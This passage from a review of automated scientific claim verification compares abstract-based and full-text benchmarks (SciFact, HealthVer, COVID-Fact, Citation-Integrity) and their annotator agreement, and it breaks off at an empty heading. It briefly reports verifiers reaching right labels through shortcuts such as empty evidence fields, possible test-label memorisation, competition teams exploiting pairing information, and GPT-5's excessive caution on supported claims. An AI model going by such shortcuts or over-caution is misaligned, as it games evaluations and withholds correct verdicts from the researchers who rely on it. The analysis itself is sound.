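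SciFact's 63% falls between the 44% of abstracts that support the whole claim and the 79% that support at least its core. The core might be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether *pkaC* becomes more active during development, but a reviewer checking the 20-hour peak needs the detail, which 56% of the abstracts did not contain. SciFact's claims include less of this detail because each makes only one point.

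Wang and colleagues warn that the labels are an aid to analysis, not expert annotations. Software also extracted the claims from the database pages, and some claims may have lost necessary context. An abstract could then look insufficient only because the claim was unclear.

They then tested how well a search program could find the cited paper among 20,447 papers on *Dictyostelium*, given only the claim. The program ranks papers by shared words and by similarity of meaning, merges the two lists, and re-sorts the top 1,000 with a neural network. One run searched only abstracts, while the other also searched the bodies of the papers, cut into chunks, and ranked each paper by its highest-ranked chunk. The table covers claims with at least one cited paper available in full. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) here gives no credit for a paper ranked below tenth.

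| The cited abstract | Pairs | Cited paper in top 1,000, abstracts only | With full text | MRR, abstracts only | With full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the detail | 707 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Supports only the core | 585 | 98.6% | 99.8% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Is insufficient | 350 | 78.4% | 97.2% | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The abstract-only results give some support to Llama's labels. The search program did not use the labels, yet it did worst on the pairs Llama had labeled insufficient. This is only a partial check, because when a claim shares few words with an abstract, Llama is likely to label the pair insufficient and the search program is likely to do badly on it.

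Full text helped most where the abstract was insufficient, improving the cited paper's ranking for 46.6% of those claims and worsening it for 8.0%. One such claim is "gefE null mutants are less sensitive to DIF than wild type." Null mutants lack a working copy of the gene, and DIF is a signal that makes the amoeba's cells specialize. When the program searched abstracts alone, the cited paper ranked 54th, because its abstract covers development only broadly. With full text it ranked first, because the finding about DIF is in the body. An annotator following SciFact's rules would have to label this pair NEI, although the paper supports the claim.

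Not all of the other insufficient abstracts belong to papers like this one. Even with full text, the MRR for that group reached only 0.39. Wang and colleagues think that ranking papers by chunks is harder, but they also acknowledge that some cited papers may not clearly support the claim. Their test measures whether a program can find the paper, so we still don't know how many of the 387 claims the papers would settle.

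### How much of a paper is in its abstract

Studies that count everything in a paper give much lower figures than 63%. Blake (2010), in *Beyond Genes, Proteins, and Abstracts*, analyzed 29 biomedical articles and found that fewer than 7.84% of their claims were reported in the abstract. *Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* reports a similar result for molecular events, such as one protein regulating another, that a program extracted from papers. Only 7% of the events in the body of a paper also appeared in its abstract, and only 37% appeared in any abstract in the collection. Extraction errors could make these figures too low, since an event that the program missed in the abstract counts as absent. *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text* mentions an earlier count for a single article, whose abstract contained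 seven of 19 molecular interactions.

These numbers are compatible with SciFact's because they measure something different. Authors tend to cite a paper's main findings, which the abstract is meant to report, and hardly anyone cites its many minor results. The database curators wanted more specific facts, so their claims fall somewhere in between. A verifier that checks citations of main findings may therefore manage with abstracts most of the time, but one that has to check doses, sample sizes or laboratory methods will not.

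*Textpresso*, which introduced a search system for biological papers, shows that abstracts leave out some kinds of information more often than others. An expert sorted 965 articles on the worm *C. elegans* by the types of data they contained. Keyword searches had a recall of about 45% on abstracts and 95% on full texts. For some types, such as antibody data, recall was only about 10% on abstracts, against about 70% on full texts.

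Searching full texts also returned more irrelevant material. Precision in the *Textpresso* test fell from 52% to 30%. Likewise, the program that extracted molecular events found 43 events per 100 sentences in abstracts but only 25 in full texts.

### Abstracts that disagree with the paper

Abstracts can be wrong as well as incomplete. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, collected 17 biomedical studies and found a median inconsistency of 39% between abstracts and full reports. That figure is not a good estimate for published papers, because eleven of the studies compared conference abstracts with articles that appeared later, sometimes after researchers had collected more data. The other six compared abstracts with their own papers.

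| Field | Articles | Problem abstracts | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 264 | 18–68%, depending on the journal | Data that differ from the body or are missing from it |
| Psychology | 400 | 13% | Information that conflicts with the body or is missing from it |
| Pharmacy | 243 | 61% | The same, plus departures from the journal's instructions and misplaced information |
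| Spinal surgery | 40 | 75% | The same as for psychology, plus omitted negative results |
| Diagnostic tests | 126 | 23% | Only the best results, or stronger conclusions than in the body |
| Trials with no significant main result | 72 | 58% | Conclusions that put a favorable gloss on the result |

The definitions explain some of the spread. A departure from a journal's instructions doesn't matter to a verifier, but a wrong number does, and 25% of the pharmacy abstracts had at least one. A later study of 55 articles in children's orthopedics, *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, also found mismatches, most often in correlations and the criteria for including patients.

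Abstracts can also report the data accurately but overstate what the data mean. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the language model GPT-OSS 120B to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly authors state their main result in different parts of a paper. Across 14,149 articles from eight journals, the average rating was higher for the abstract than for the discussion in six journals and about the same in the other two, the humanities and social science journals.

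Thelwall used one model and one publisher. He did not compare the ratings with human judgments, because he wanted to know how a language model would read the text. A firmer tone in the abstract does not prove that the claim is wrong, but if the abstract leaves out the discussion's caveats, a verifier could accept a citing sentence that omits them too.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, compare claims with evidence more directly. They call the use of abstracts as the main source of evidence "a key limitation" of claim verification, because abstracts can overstate results or leave out details. Their system takes claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine learning papers, retrieves evidence from the body, and scores each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). To test it, they reworded a claim from one paper in several ways and kept the evidence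 the same. A version with "formally prove" scored 0.85, since the evidence was experimental and included no proof, while one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. On a sample of 30 claims, the automatic scores used to train the system agreed fairly well with those of two human evaluators (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

### How an overstated abstract produces a wrong verdict

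*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trial that compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The main outcome was how long the disease took to progress. The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. Treatment A might have reduced the rate of progression by as much as 26% or raised it by as much as 14%, so the trial did not show which treatment was better. The abstract's conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B". Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten the abstract without this positive interpretation, and their version concludes that A "was not more effective".

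Suppose another author cites the trial for the claim that A works at least as well as B. A verifier with the original abstract finds a sentence that closely matches the claim, so it returns "supports" with that sentence as its rationale. The verdict doesn't look doubtful, so nobody has a reason to open the paper. If the evidence had been missing from the abstract, a cautious verifier would have returned NEI, and someone might have checked the full text.

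This abstract includes the numbers, so a careful verifier might notice that the confidence interval does not justify the conclusion. But the verifier could not use results the abstract leaves out. The rewritten version adds two of these, the death rates in both groups and the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly.

Yun and colleagues tested 22 language models on 30 pairs of original and rewritten abstracts. The models rated each treatment's likelihood of benefiting patients from 0 to 10. Human experts had rated treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the original versions, and every model showed a larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified overstated abstracts with 97% accuracy when asked to look for them, yet it still rated treatments about 2.5 points higher when it read plain-language summaries of those abstracts. Yun and colleagues also found that suitable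 prompts can reduce the effect. These models are well behind current ones, and rating a treatment is not the same task as verifying a claim.

An abstract-based benchmark can't detect this kind of error. The annotator reads the same abstract as the verifier, finds the same sentence and chooses the same label, so the verdict counts as correct.

Reading the full text only when the abstract yields an NEI verdict does not solve the problem either. The system built by Sadeghi and colleagues, which settled 67% of its test claims from abstracts, never rechecks a "supports" or "contradicts" verdict. For the first stage they chose GPT-5.4, which tends to output NEI in uncertain cases, after finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 34% of the NEI pairs as supported. A cautious model is useful when the abstract contains too little evidence, but much less so when the abstract makes a clear but overstated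 claim.

Errors in abstracts can also make an accurate citation look wrong. If the body of a paper gives a response rate of 24% and the abstract misprints it as 42%, a claim that cites the correct figure will get a "contradicts" verdict.

"Supports" may be the right or wrong verdict on the cancer trial, depending on what the verifier is for. The citing author has repeated the paper's conclusion accurately, so a tool that only checks for misquotation should accept the citation, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the trial's results justify the sentence should reject it. Annotators who work from whole papers will find such conflicts between conclusions and results, so their instructions need to specify which one decides the label.

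## What a score on abstracts depends on

VeriSci is the baseline verifier that Wadden and colleagues built for SciFact in 2020. In two tests on the same test claims, both using only abstracts, its F1 fell from 83.3 to 46.5 when it had to find more of the evidence itself.

### VeriSci with and without help

VeriSci ranks SciFact's 5,183 abstracts by the words they share with the claim and keeps the top three. A neural network then uses the claim to score each sentence in those abstracts from 0 to 1 and keeps the sentences above a threshold. Another network takes the claim and the kept sentences and outputs a label. If no sentence passes the threshold, the label is NEI.

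To see where errors arise, Wadden and colleagues replaced the search steps with the annotators' answers. The scores below use SciFact's stricter measure, which requires the right label and a complete rationale.

| What VeriSci receives | What it still has to do | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold abstracts and gold sentences | Judge the claim | 83.3 |
| Gold abstracts | Pick sentences and judge | 72.7 |
| Gold sentences from any gold abstract it finds | Find abstracts and judge | 67.2 |
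| Only the claim | Find abstracts, pick sentences and judge | 46.5 |

When VeriSci picks its own sentences instead of using the gold ones, its score drops by 10.6 points if it is given the gold abstracts, and by 20.7 points (from 67.2 to 46.5) if it has to find the abstracts itself. The sentence picker is the same in both cases, but VeriSci's own search also returns irrelevant abstracts. The annotators marked no sentences in those, so they do no harm when VeriSci is given the gold sentences. When it isn't, it picks sentences from irrelevant abstracts and labels them. Its precision drops from 88.9 to 46.6, while its recall drops only from 54.1 to 46.4.

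In the tests with gold abstracts, every abstract either supports or contradicts the claim. NEI is never the right answer, so these tests can't reveal this weakness. A score of 83.3 on them is therefore no evidence that VeriSci would notice when an author has cited a paper on a different subject.

Chance also affects the scores, since there are only 300 test claims. Wadden and colleagues resampled the claims 10,000 times and found standard deviations of 2.4 to 3.2 points for these four scores. The gaps in the table are much larger than that, but a two-point gap between two verifiers could easily be due to chance.

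VeriSci rarely got a label right without also finding the right sentences. When only the label had to be right, its score rose by only two points with gold abstracts and by one point in the open setting. But finding the right sentences in an abstract is fairly easy. In experiments by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, a simple ranking program placed a gold sentence first for 56% of SciFact claims and in the top five for 94%. Five sentences picked at random would include a single gold sentence half the time in a ten-sentence abstract, but one time in 40 in a 200-sentence paper.

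### Correct labels without the evidence

On COVID-Fact, by contrast, a verifier often got the label right without finding the gold evidence. Saakyan and colleagues' verifier searches Google for the claim, takes the five sentences most similar to it from the top five pages, and labels the claim "supported" or "refuted". Its accuracy was 83.5% with gold evidence and 84.7% with the sentences it found.

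The five sentences included a gold one for only 52.4% of the claims, even though the two figures above suggest that the search works perfectly. The score that requires both a correct label and at least one gold sentence was 43.3%.

If all these figures cover the same test claims, they also show how often the label was right when the search failed. The table compares this verifier with one that Saakyan and colleagues trained on SciFact instead.

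| Search result | Share of claims | Correct labels, trained on COVID-Fact | Correct labels, trained on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one gold sentence | 52% | 83% | 70% |
| No gold sentence | 48% | 87% | 35% |

The verifier trained on SciFact did much worse without a gold sentence, as expected. The one trained on COVID-Fact did slightly better without one, so it must have reached the right labels using something other than the gold evidence.

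One likely reason is that most of the test claims are refuted, and software made these by altering true claims. The search used the altered wording, so it probably missed the gold sentences mostly for refuted claims. A model that has learned to answer "refuted" when the retrieved sentences don't fit the claim would get those claims right.

Some verdicts may also be based on good evidence that nobody marked. Several web pages can report the same finding, and the crowd workers often disagreed about which sentences were evidence. Therefore, 43.3% probably understates how often the verifier had a sound basis for its label, while 84.7% overstates it. A reviewer who receives a correct verdict with irrelevant sentences still has to read the paper to confirm it.

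Large language models can also answer from memory. Kumar gave GPT-4o the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" with no evidence. The model answered that the claim was contradicted. The medical literature does contradict it, but the correct label was NEI (not enough information) because the test supplied no evidence. If the test had included a paper showing that statins lower cholesterol, the same answer would have counted as correct even if the model had ignored the paper.

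### From VeriSci to MultiVerS

The 2021 competition on SciFact's data, known as the SCIVER shared task, attracted 11 teams. In seven weeks they raised the best F1 for label plus rationale from VeriSci's 46.5 to 67.2. Wadden and Lo describe several sources of improvement:

- Re-sorting the search results with a neural network raised the share of relevant abstracts in the top three from 69.4% to 86.6%.
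- A larger language model raised the score for judging gold evidence from 80.2 to 88.2.
- Training on irrelevant abstracts made verifiers less likely to find evidence where there was none.

Better search improved the final score less than one might expect. Re-sorting the search results with a neural model raised the score of VerT5erini, one of the two leading systems, from 59.2 to 62.7. Adding SciFact's 300 development claims to its training data then raised it to 67.0, so training on more claims of the same kind helped at least as much as better search.

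The other leader, ParagraphJoint, scored 67.2, almost the same as VerT5erini, but had higher precision (73.7 against 62.9) and lower recall (61.7 against 71.6). Someone searching the literature for all the evidence would therefore prefer VerT5erini.

Later in 2021, Wadden and colleagues introduced MultiVerS, which predicts a label from the whole abstract. VeriSci and VerT5erini predict it from only the sentences they have selected, which may be unclear on their own. For example, an abstract that contradicts the claim "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms" contains the words "no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen", but only the rest of the abstract shows that this is about COVID-19.

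MultiVerS works as follows:

1. It joins the claim, the title and all the sentences of the abstract into one text, with a marker at the start and another after each sentence.
2. A language model called Longformer, designed for long texts, computes a numerical representation of every word and marker. Most words draw only on nearby words, but the markers and the words of the claim draw on the entire text.
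3. One classifier predicts the label from the start marker. Another uses each sentence's marker to predict whether that sentence belongs to the rationale.
4. If the label is NEI, MultiVerS returns no sentences. Otherwise it returns every sentence with a probability above 0.5, or the most probable one if none reaches that level.

Missing the right sentence therefore no longer causes a wrong label. But the model may not have based the label on the sentences it returns, so a person who checks them may not be checking the evidence the model used.

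Wadden and colleagues tested how much context helps on 128 claim-abstract pairs. On the 46 pairs whose gold sentences could be understood only with the rest of the abstract, MultiVerS, which reads the whole abstract, had an F1 of 72.7, compared with 70.0 for a similar system that picked sentences first. On the 82 pairs with self-contained gold sentences, MultiVerS scored 84.5 and the other system 90.7. Reading the whole abstract helped far more when training data was scarce. With no training on SciFact's claims, MultiVerS scored 46.7 on the benchmark and the other system 22.5.

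MultiVerS scored a label F1 of 80.9 when it was given the gold abstracts. Wadden and colleagues also had two people label the same 151 pairs, and scoring one annotator against the other gave an F1 of 89.1. The researchers concluded that judging an abstract known to contain evidence may be nearly "solved", provided each claim makes only one point and about 1,000 labeled claims from the same field are available for training. A sentence in a manuscript often makes several points, and nobody knows in advance whether the cited abstract contains evidence.

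### Searching half a million abstracts

SciFact-Open tests 279 of SciFact's 300 test claims against 500,000 abstracts instead of 5,183. Wadden and colleagues drew the abstracts at random from about 6.5 million papers in medicine and biology, without the preference for well-regarded journals used in building SciFact.

Nobody could read every abstract for every claim, so they used a method called pooling:

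1. A search program retrieved 50 abstracts for each claim.
2. Four verifiers, including two versions of MultiVerS, judged these claim-abstract pairs and gave a confidence for each verdict.
3. Each verifier's 250 most confident "supports" or "contradicts" verdicts went into a pool. Because of overlaps, the pool contained 732 pairs rather than 1,000.
4. Annotators read these pairs and found evidence in 251 of them, which joined the 209 pairs already known from SciFact.

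All pairs that nobody had read counted as NEI. The table gives F1 for labels alone.

| Verifier | Gold abstracts supplied | Search among 5,183 | Search among 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci | 74.7 | 47.4 | not tested |
| VerT5erini | 81.7 | 68.2 | 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 74.1 | 69.1 | 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 80.9 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

VerT5erini performs best of the four systems when given gold abstracts, but worst of the three tested on the large collection. There it had a recall of 67.2 and a precision of only 25.0, while MultiVerS had a recall of 40.7 and a precision of 73.6. Wadden and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, because MultiVerS had seen 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one and VerT5erini had seen none. This difference in training mattered much less on the small collection.

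Some of the drop may be due to pooling. VerT5erini's precision and recall imply that it returned about 1,240 "supports" or "contradicts" verdicts, far more than the annotators could cover by checking 732 new pairs. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be correct verdicts on pairs that nobody checked.

Wadden and colleagues checked how much the pool had missed. The pool would have recovered 82% of the evidence already known from SciFact, and reading further down each verifier's list turned up fewer new pairs. But when they left out the pairs that only one verifier contributed, that verifier's score usually fell by about 15%. A new verifier is at the same disadvantage, because it gets no credit for evidence that the original four missed.

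The averages also depend heavily on a few popular topics. Half of the evidence belongs to 34 claims, such as the claim that obesity is partly genetic, which has 19 relevant abstracts. A verifier that handles these claims well can get a good F1 score and still do badly on the more specialized ones.

The larger collection also contained many near matches. Annotators checked 206 claim-abstract pairs for them and found 91, in which the abstract was narrower than the claim, broader, or about a related subject. One claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reports longer survival only for women with gynecological cancer. SciFact-Open labels this pair "supports", although a peer reviewer would probably ask the author to narrow the claim.

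### How the mix of labels changes the score

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested a small model that compares the claim with one sentence at a time. For each of five sentences, the model gives the probability that the sentence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Their program adds up the support probabilities, weighted by each sentence's relevance, to get a total S. It does the same with the contradiction probabilities to get C, and then computes:

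P(supports) = S/(S + C) and P(contradicts) = C/(S + C)

The program answers "supports" or "contradicts" if the corresponding value is at least 0.52, and NEI otherwise. Since the two values add up to 1, NEI is possible only when both lie between 0.48 and 0.52, so the program can hardly ever answer NEI, even if all five sentences are irrelevant.

This did no harm on the 166 SciFact claims used to choose the threshold, because none of them was labeled NEI (not enough information). On those claims, the program's macro-F1 over the other two labels was 0.72. In the final test, where half the claims were NEI, its macro-F1 over all three labels was 0.32.

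Real citations also differ from the benchmarks in their mix of supported and contradicted claims. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, trained two small verifiers at the US National Library of Medicine. One averaged 73% accuracy on five biomedical datasets, including SciFact and HealthVer. They ran that verifier on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines, giving it the titles and abstracts of the cited papers, and it flagged about 5% of the citations as contradicted by their source. Two annotators read 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed 32.

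A third of SciFact's test claims are contradicted, but guideline authors seldom cite papers that contradict their claims, so a contradiction flag is less likely to be correct in a guideline. Checking the flags may still be worth the effort, since 17 of the 32 confirmed contradictions concerned how well a treatment works.

A benchmark's design can also reveal answers. In a 2026 competition on claims within scientific papers, teams exploited information about how the examples were paired. According to the *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), this made the task much easier than intended, and the teams' scores dropped without that information.

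### Large language models on SciFact and HealthVer

Kumar compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with smaller models trained on about 1,000 examples from each benchmark. The GPT models had no such training, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. All the models received the annotated evidence, so none had to search for it.

| F1 | SciFact: supports | SciFact: contradicts | SciFact: NEI | SciFact: average | HealthVer: average |
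|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 65.2 |

Mistral-7B has the best average on SciFact only because of its perfect score on "not enough information" (NEI) claims, which results from their empty evidence fields. GPT-4o scores nine points higher on contradicted claims and about the same on supported ones. Kumar's conclusion that Mistral-7B outperforms GPT-4o on SciFact therefore depends on a flaw in the test.

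HealthVer has no empty fields, but the GPT models still do far worse on it than models trained on it. Sarrouti and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model from 2020, on HealthVer's full training set and reached a macro-F1 of 79.6. GPT-5 recognized only 8.8% of the supported pairs, which Kumar attributes to excessive caution.

Another reason for the gap may be HealthVer's rule that support for one of a claim's several points is enough to count the claim as supported. Only the trained models could learn this rule, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with it rather than a better understanding of the evidence.

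The large models that Jin and colleagues tested, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, performed similarly, with average accuracies between 71.7% and 73.6% on the five datasets. Their scores don't mean that they had reached the limit of the task. To find out what was lowering scores, two annotators reviewed 20 errors per dataset from each of the team's own small verifiers.

On SciFact, 21 of 40 supposed errors were judged to be acceptable answers. On HealthVer, 22 of 40 were judged acceptable, and in another eight cases the claim itself was judged faulty. For example, one claim in the collection is that software exists for automatically analyzing a certain type of microscope image. It is labeled "supports", although the abstract is about producing such images, not analyzing them.

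The annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, which may have made them more willing to accept its answer. But they reviewed only cases where the verifier disagreed with the label, so they would have missed wrong labels that it had matched. When around half the remaining errors are disputable, a lead of a point or two on SciFact is not a reason to choose one model over another.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

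A verifier used on real manuscripts will have to check claims unlike those it was trained on. Researchers can simulate this by training a model on one benchmark and testing it on another.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1 if trained on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SciFact | HealthVer | 36.6 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | SciFact | HealthVer | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HealthVer | SciFact | 69.3 | 88.4 |
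| RoBERTa-large | SciFact | COVID-Fact | 57.0 | 82.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | COVID-Fact | SciFact, without NEI | 80.0 | 83.0 |

After training on SciFact, BERT-base scored 39.3% accuracy on HealthVer, slightly less than it would have scored by always answering "not enough information". Sarrouti and colleagues found that models trained on HealthVer transferred better, which they attribute partly to its more complex claims. But HealthVer also has about 13 times as many training examples as SciFact has training claims.

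Kumar removed the difference in training set size by training Mistral-7B on 1,008 examples from each dataset, and HealthVer still transferred better than SciFact. He attributes this to SciFact's empty evidence fields, so a model trained on SciFact's full abstracts might transfer better.

A model trained on COVID-Fact appears to transfer almost perfectly to SciFact, but it only had to choose between two labels, because Saakyan and colleagues had removed the "not enough information" (NEI) claims and supplied the gold evidence. They take the result as evidence that their automated dataset is as good as SciFact's mostly manual one.

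The ability to detect contradictions transfers especially badly between datasets. Kumar trained BioLinkBERT, a biomedical language model, on all of HealthVer and tested it on SciFact, where its F1 was 77.9 for supported claims but only 29.1 for contradicted ones. A peer reviewer who relied on such a model in a new field could miss the most serious citation errors even if the model's overall accuracy looked tolerable.

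A few labeled examples from the new field can raise a model's score considerably. Without any, MultiVerS had an F1 of 30.7 on HealthVer, mostly because it found only a fifth of the evidence. Its F1 rose to 54.7 after training on 45 HealthVer claims and to 77.6 with the full training set. On SciFact, training on 45 claims raised its F1 from 46.7 to 63.3.

### Test claims in the training data

Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, which may include the benchmarks. A model trained on a test claim and its label can repeat the label without using the evidence.

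This was hardly a concern in the 2021 competition, because the organizers published the test claims but withheld the labels. The labels became easier to find in 2022, when SciFact-Open was released with 279 of the 300 test claims and their original evidence. Many researchers also don't use the test set. Kumar tested his models on SciFact's development claims, and Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used its training claims, all of which have had public labels since 2020. HealthVer and COVID-Fact are also public.

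The scores are some evidence against widespread memorization. A model that had memorized HealthVer's labels would score much higher than GPT-5's 42.4, and one that had memorized SciFact's would miss fewer supported claims than GPT-5 did. But a model may have memorized only some of the claims, or may recall them only when the prompt resembles the original file. Low scores for two models also don't rule out memorization in newer ones.

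Jin and colleagues checked for overlap between the five test datasets and the 1.5 million synthetic examples they used to train their verifiers. No claim appeared in both, but 8% of the source articles did. Leaving those articles out of the test changed the average accuracy by 0.1 points for one verifier and 0.6 for the other. This rules out a large effect from overlap with the synthetic examples, but the check did not cover the text on which the underlying Llama and Qwen models were originally trained.

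A large language model may also be able to identify a true SciFact claim without using the abstract, even if it was never trained on the labels. SciFact's claims are based on frequently cited papers, so the model's training data probably includes many of those papers, or others that repeat their findings. This would help less with a citation to a paper published last month.

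## Datasets that use whole papers

Annotators who work from whole papers have far more to read. The same finding may appear in the results, the discussion and a figure legend, with different qualifications each time, so they have to choose which passages to mark as evidence. They also have to decide how much a citing sentence can differ from the paper and still be labeled "supported".

Sarol and colleagues faced both problems when they built Citation-Integrity, a corpus of real citations in biomedical papers.

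### The Citation-Integrity corpus

Sarol and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for diseases such as diabetes and COVID-19, and chose 100 highly cited papers with free full texts. For each, they randomly selected papers that cite it several times, since repeated citation suggests the source matters to the citing author. This gave them 3,063 citations, with a median of 27 per cited paper.

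Concentrating on 100 papers saves annotators a lot of reading, because they can study a paper once and then label dozens of citations to it. But many of these citations probably concern the same few findings, so the corpus is less varied than its size suggests.

The five annotators were graduate and undergraduate students in the life sciences. For each citation, they saw the paragraph around it and the full text of the cited paper. They marked the words that refer to the cited paper, then up to five pieces of evidence, each a sentence, a paragraph or a whole section. Finally, they chose one of eight labels. Nobody rewrote the citing sentences as single-point claims, which SciFact's annotators had done.

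The examples in the table are invented. They all cite an imaginary trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg in men over 60.

| Label | Meaning | Citations | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCURATE | The paper backs the citing text | 1,863 (60.82%) | The drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60. |
| CONTRADICT | The paper conflicts with the citing text | 92 (3.00%) | The drug had no effect on blood pressure in men over 60. |
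| NOT_SUBSTANTIATE | The paper is relevant but does not back everything in the citing text | 243 (7.93%) | The drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes. (The trial did not count strokes.) |
| IRRELEVANT | The paper has no information on the point | 217 (7.08%) | Zinc deficiency slows the healing of wounds. |
| OVERSIMPLIFY | The citing text simplifies or generalizes too much | 111 (3.62%) | The drug lowers blood pressure in adults. |
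| MISQUOTE | A number is wrong | 38 (1.24%) | The drug lowered blood pressure by 18 mmHg. |
| INDIRECT | The paper took the information from another source | 82 (2.68%) | A third of adults have high blood pressure. (The trial's introduction cites a survey for this.) |
| ETIQUETTE | It is unclear what the author is citing the paper for | 417 (13.61%) | Many researchers have studied blood pressure in old age [2–5]. (The trial is reference 4.) |

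Sarol and colleagues count CONTRADICT, NOT_SUBSTANTIATE and IRRELEVANT as major errors and the last four labels as minor ones. A citation with two problems gets the more serious label.

*Towards automatic detection of citation accuracy errors*, a slide presentation by Sarol, Ming and colleagues, includes a real example of a citation that contradicts its source. The citing authors wrote that hACE2, the human form of the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells, "were not observed in the gut of the mice" in an earlier study. That study reported hACE2 in the gut, mostly in the colon.

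Of the citations, 39.18% have an error. The most common error is ETIQUETTE, a category that Sarol and colleagues added to earlier schemes. It often applies when an author cites several papers at once, and it can be a sign of "citation padding", but the citing sentence may still be true. Without ETIQUETTE, the share would be 25.6%. Neither figure is an estimate for the literature as a whole, because the sample consists of famous papers and authors who cite them repeatedly.

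Contradictions make up only 3% of the citations and 8% of the errors in this corpus, whereas a third of SciFact's test claims are contradicted. A verifier that is excellent at spotting reversed findings would therefore catch few of the errors. It would also have to recognize statements that go beyond the source, which are harder to define.

### Fitting eight labels into three

Most verifiers return three labels, so Sarol and colleagues merged their eight into three for testing. They combined ACCURATE and INDIRECT into "accurate" (1,945 citations), kept IRRELEVANT separate, and combined the other five into "not accurate" (901 citations).

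ETIQUETTE citations make up 46% of the "not accurate" group, and contradictions make up only 10%. A verifier that missed every contradiction could still find 90% of the group, while one that found only the contradictions would find 10%. Measuring how well a verifier detects serious errors therefore requires results for the original eight labels.

The merged group is also poorly suited to evaluating verifiers that have a "partially supported" verdict. Mocan and colleagues point out that their tool often gives this cautious verdict on oversimplified or weakly substantiated citations. A reviewer would find that useful, but it counts as wrong because the gold label is a refutation.

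Annotators marked no clear evidence for IRRELEVANT and ETIQUETTE citations, which together make up a fifth of the corpus (634). Anyone using the gold-evidence setting has to decide what to give the verifier for these citations. If it receives nothing, it may learn that an empty evidence field means an error, a shortcut like the one Kumar's models learned on SciFact.

### How far the annotators agreed

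Sarol and colleagues had several annotators independently label citations to the first 30 papers and measured their agreement. Kappa for the labels rose from 0.18 in the first phase of the work to 0.31 in the second, and kappa for the evidence sentences rose from 0.20 to 0.37. All four values are far below 0.67, the level under which a rule of thumb treats agreement as doubtful.

Kappa can be converted to the percentage of items on which two annotators agree. If the annotators used the eight labels in the same proportions as the finished corpus, two of them would agree on 40% of citations by chance. A kappa of 0.31 then means they chose the same label for about 59%. The same calculation gives about 84% for SciFact.

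Low agreement on evidence is less worrying than it looks, because two annotators can mark different sentences and both be right. Suppose a paper has 200 sentences, and the finding that supports a citation appears in sentence 90, in the results, and again in sentence 160, in the discussion. If one annotator marks only sentence 90 and the other marks only sentence 160, they agree on the 198 sentences they left unmarked, but kappa is about zero because they marked none in common. Sarol and colleagues mention this problem. Annotators could also mark a whole section where a colleague had marked one sentence, and every sentence in that section then counted as evidence.

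If a verifier returns sentence 160 and the gold evidence is sentence 90, the scoring counts a miss, even if sentence 160 is also relevant. Sarol and colleagues could not guarantee that their annotators had marked all the relevant evidence, so scores for evidence localization on their corpus are probably somewhat too low.

Disagreement about the labels is more serious. Sarol and colleagues attribute some of it to categories that differ only in degree. For example, the claim "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults" could be labeled OVERSIMPLIFY because the trial tested only older men, or NOT_SUBSTANTIATE because the trial has no data on women. Both labels are defensible, but OVERSIMPLIFY is a minor error and NOT_SUBSTANTIATE is a major one.

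BioMedSumm had already found low agreement on whole papers. Its figure of 21.7% and the kappa of 0.37 both measure agreement on which passages to choose, but they are on different scales, so we can't tell from them which group agreed more.

In both datasets, annotators worked with the original citing text, which Wadden and colleagues consider harder to verify than single-point claims. SciFact has both shorter documents and simpler claims, so comparing it with these datasets can't show whether its annotators agreed more because they read abstracts or because the claims had been rewritten.

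A newer dataset suggests that annotators can agree more closely than this on real citations. For *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three experts with a background in information science labeled 1,444 citations among papers in information and library science. They revised their guidelines after each of several trial rounds. Their kappa was 0.748 for six categories and 0.752 when these were merged into three.

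| Dataset | What annotators judged | Kappa for labels | Agreement on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Single-point claims, abstracts | 0.75 | Kappa 0.71 |
| Citation-Integrity, first phase | Original citing text, full papers | 0.18 | Kappa 0.20 |
| Citation-Integrity, second phase | Original citing text, full papers | 0.31 | Kappa 0.37 |
| BioMedSumm | Original citing text, full papers | none | 21.7% |
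| *Understanding before verifying* | Citations in the experts' own field | 0.75 | not reported |

Merging the categories in Citation-Integrity barely changed how often annotators agreed, so fine distinctions may not be the main problem. Another possible explanation is expertise, since Sarol and colleagues think specialists in each paper's subject might have agreed more, but they could not hire any.

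### What wrong labels do to a score

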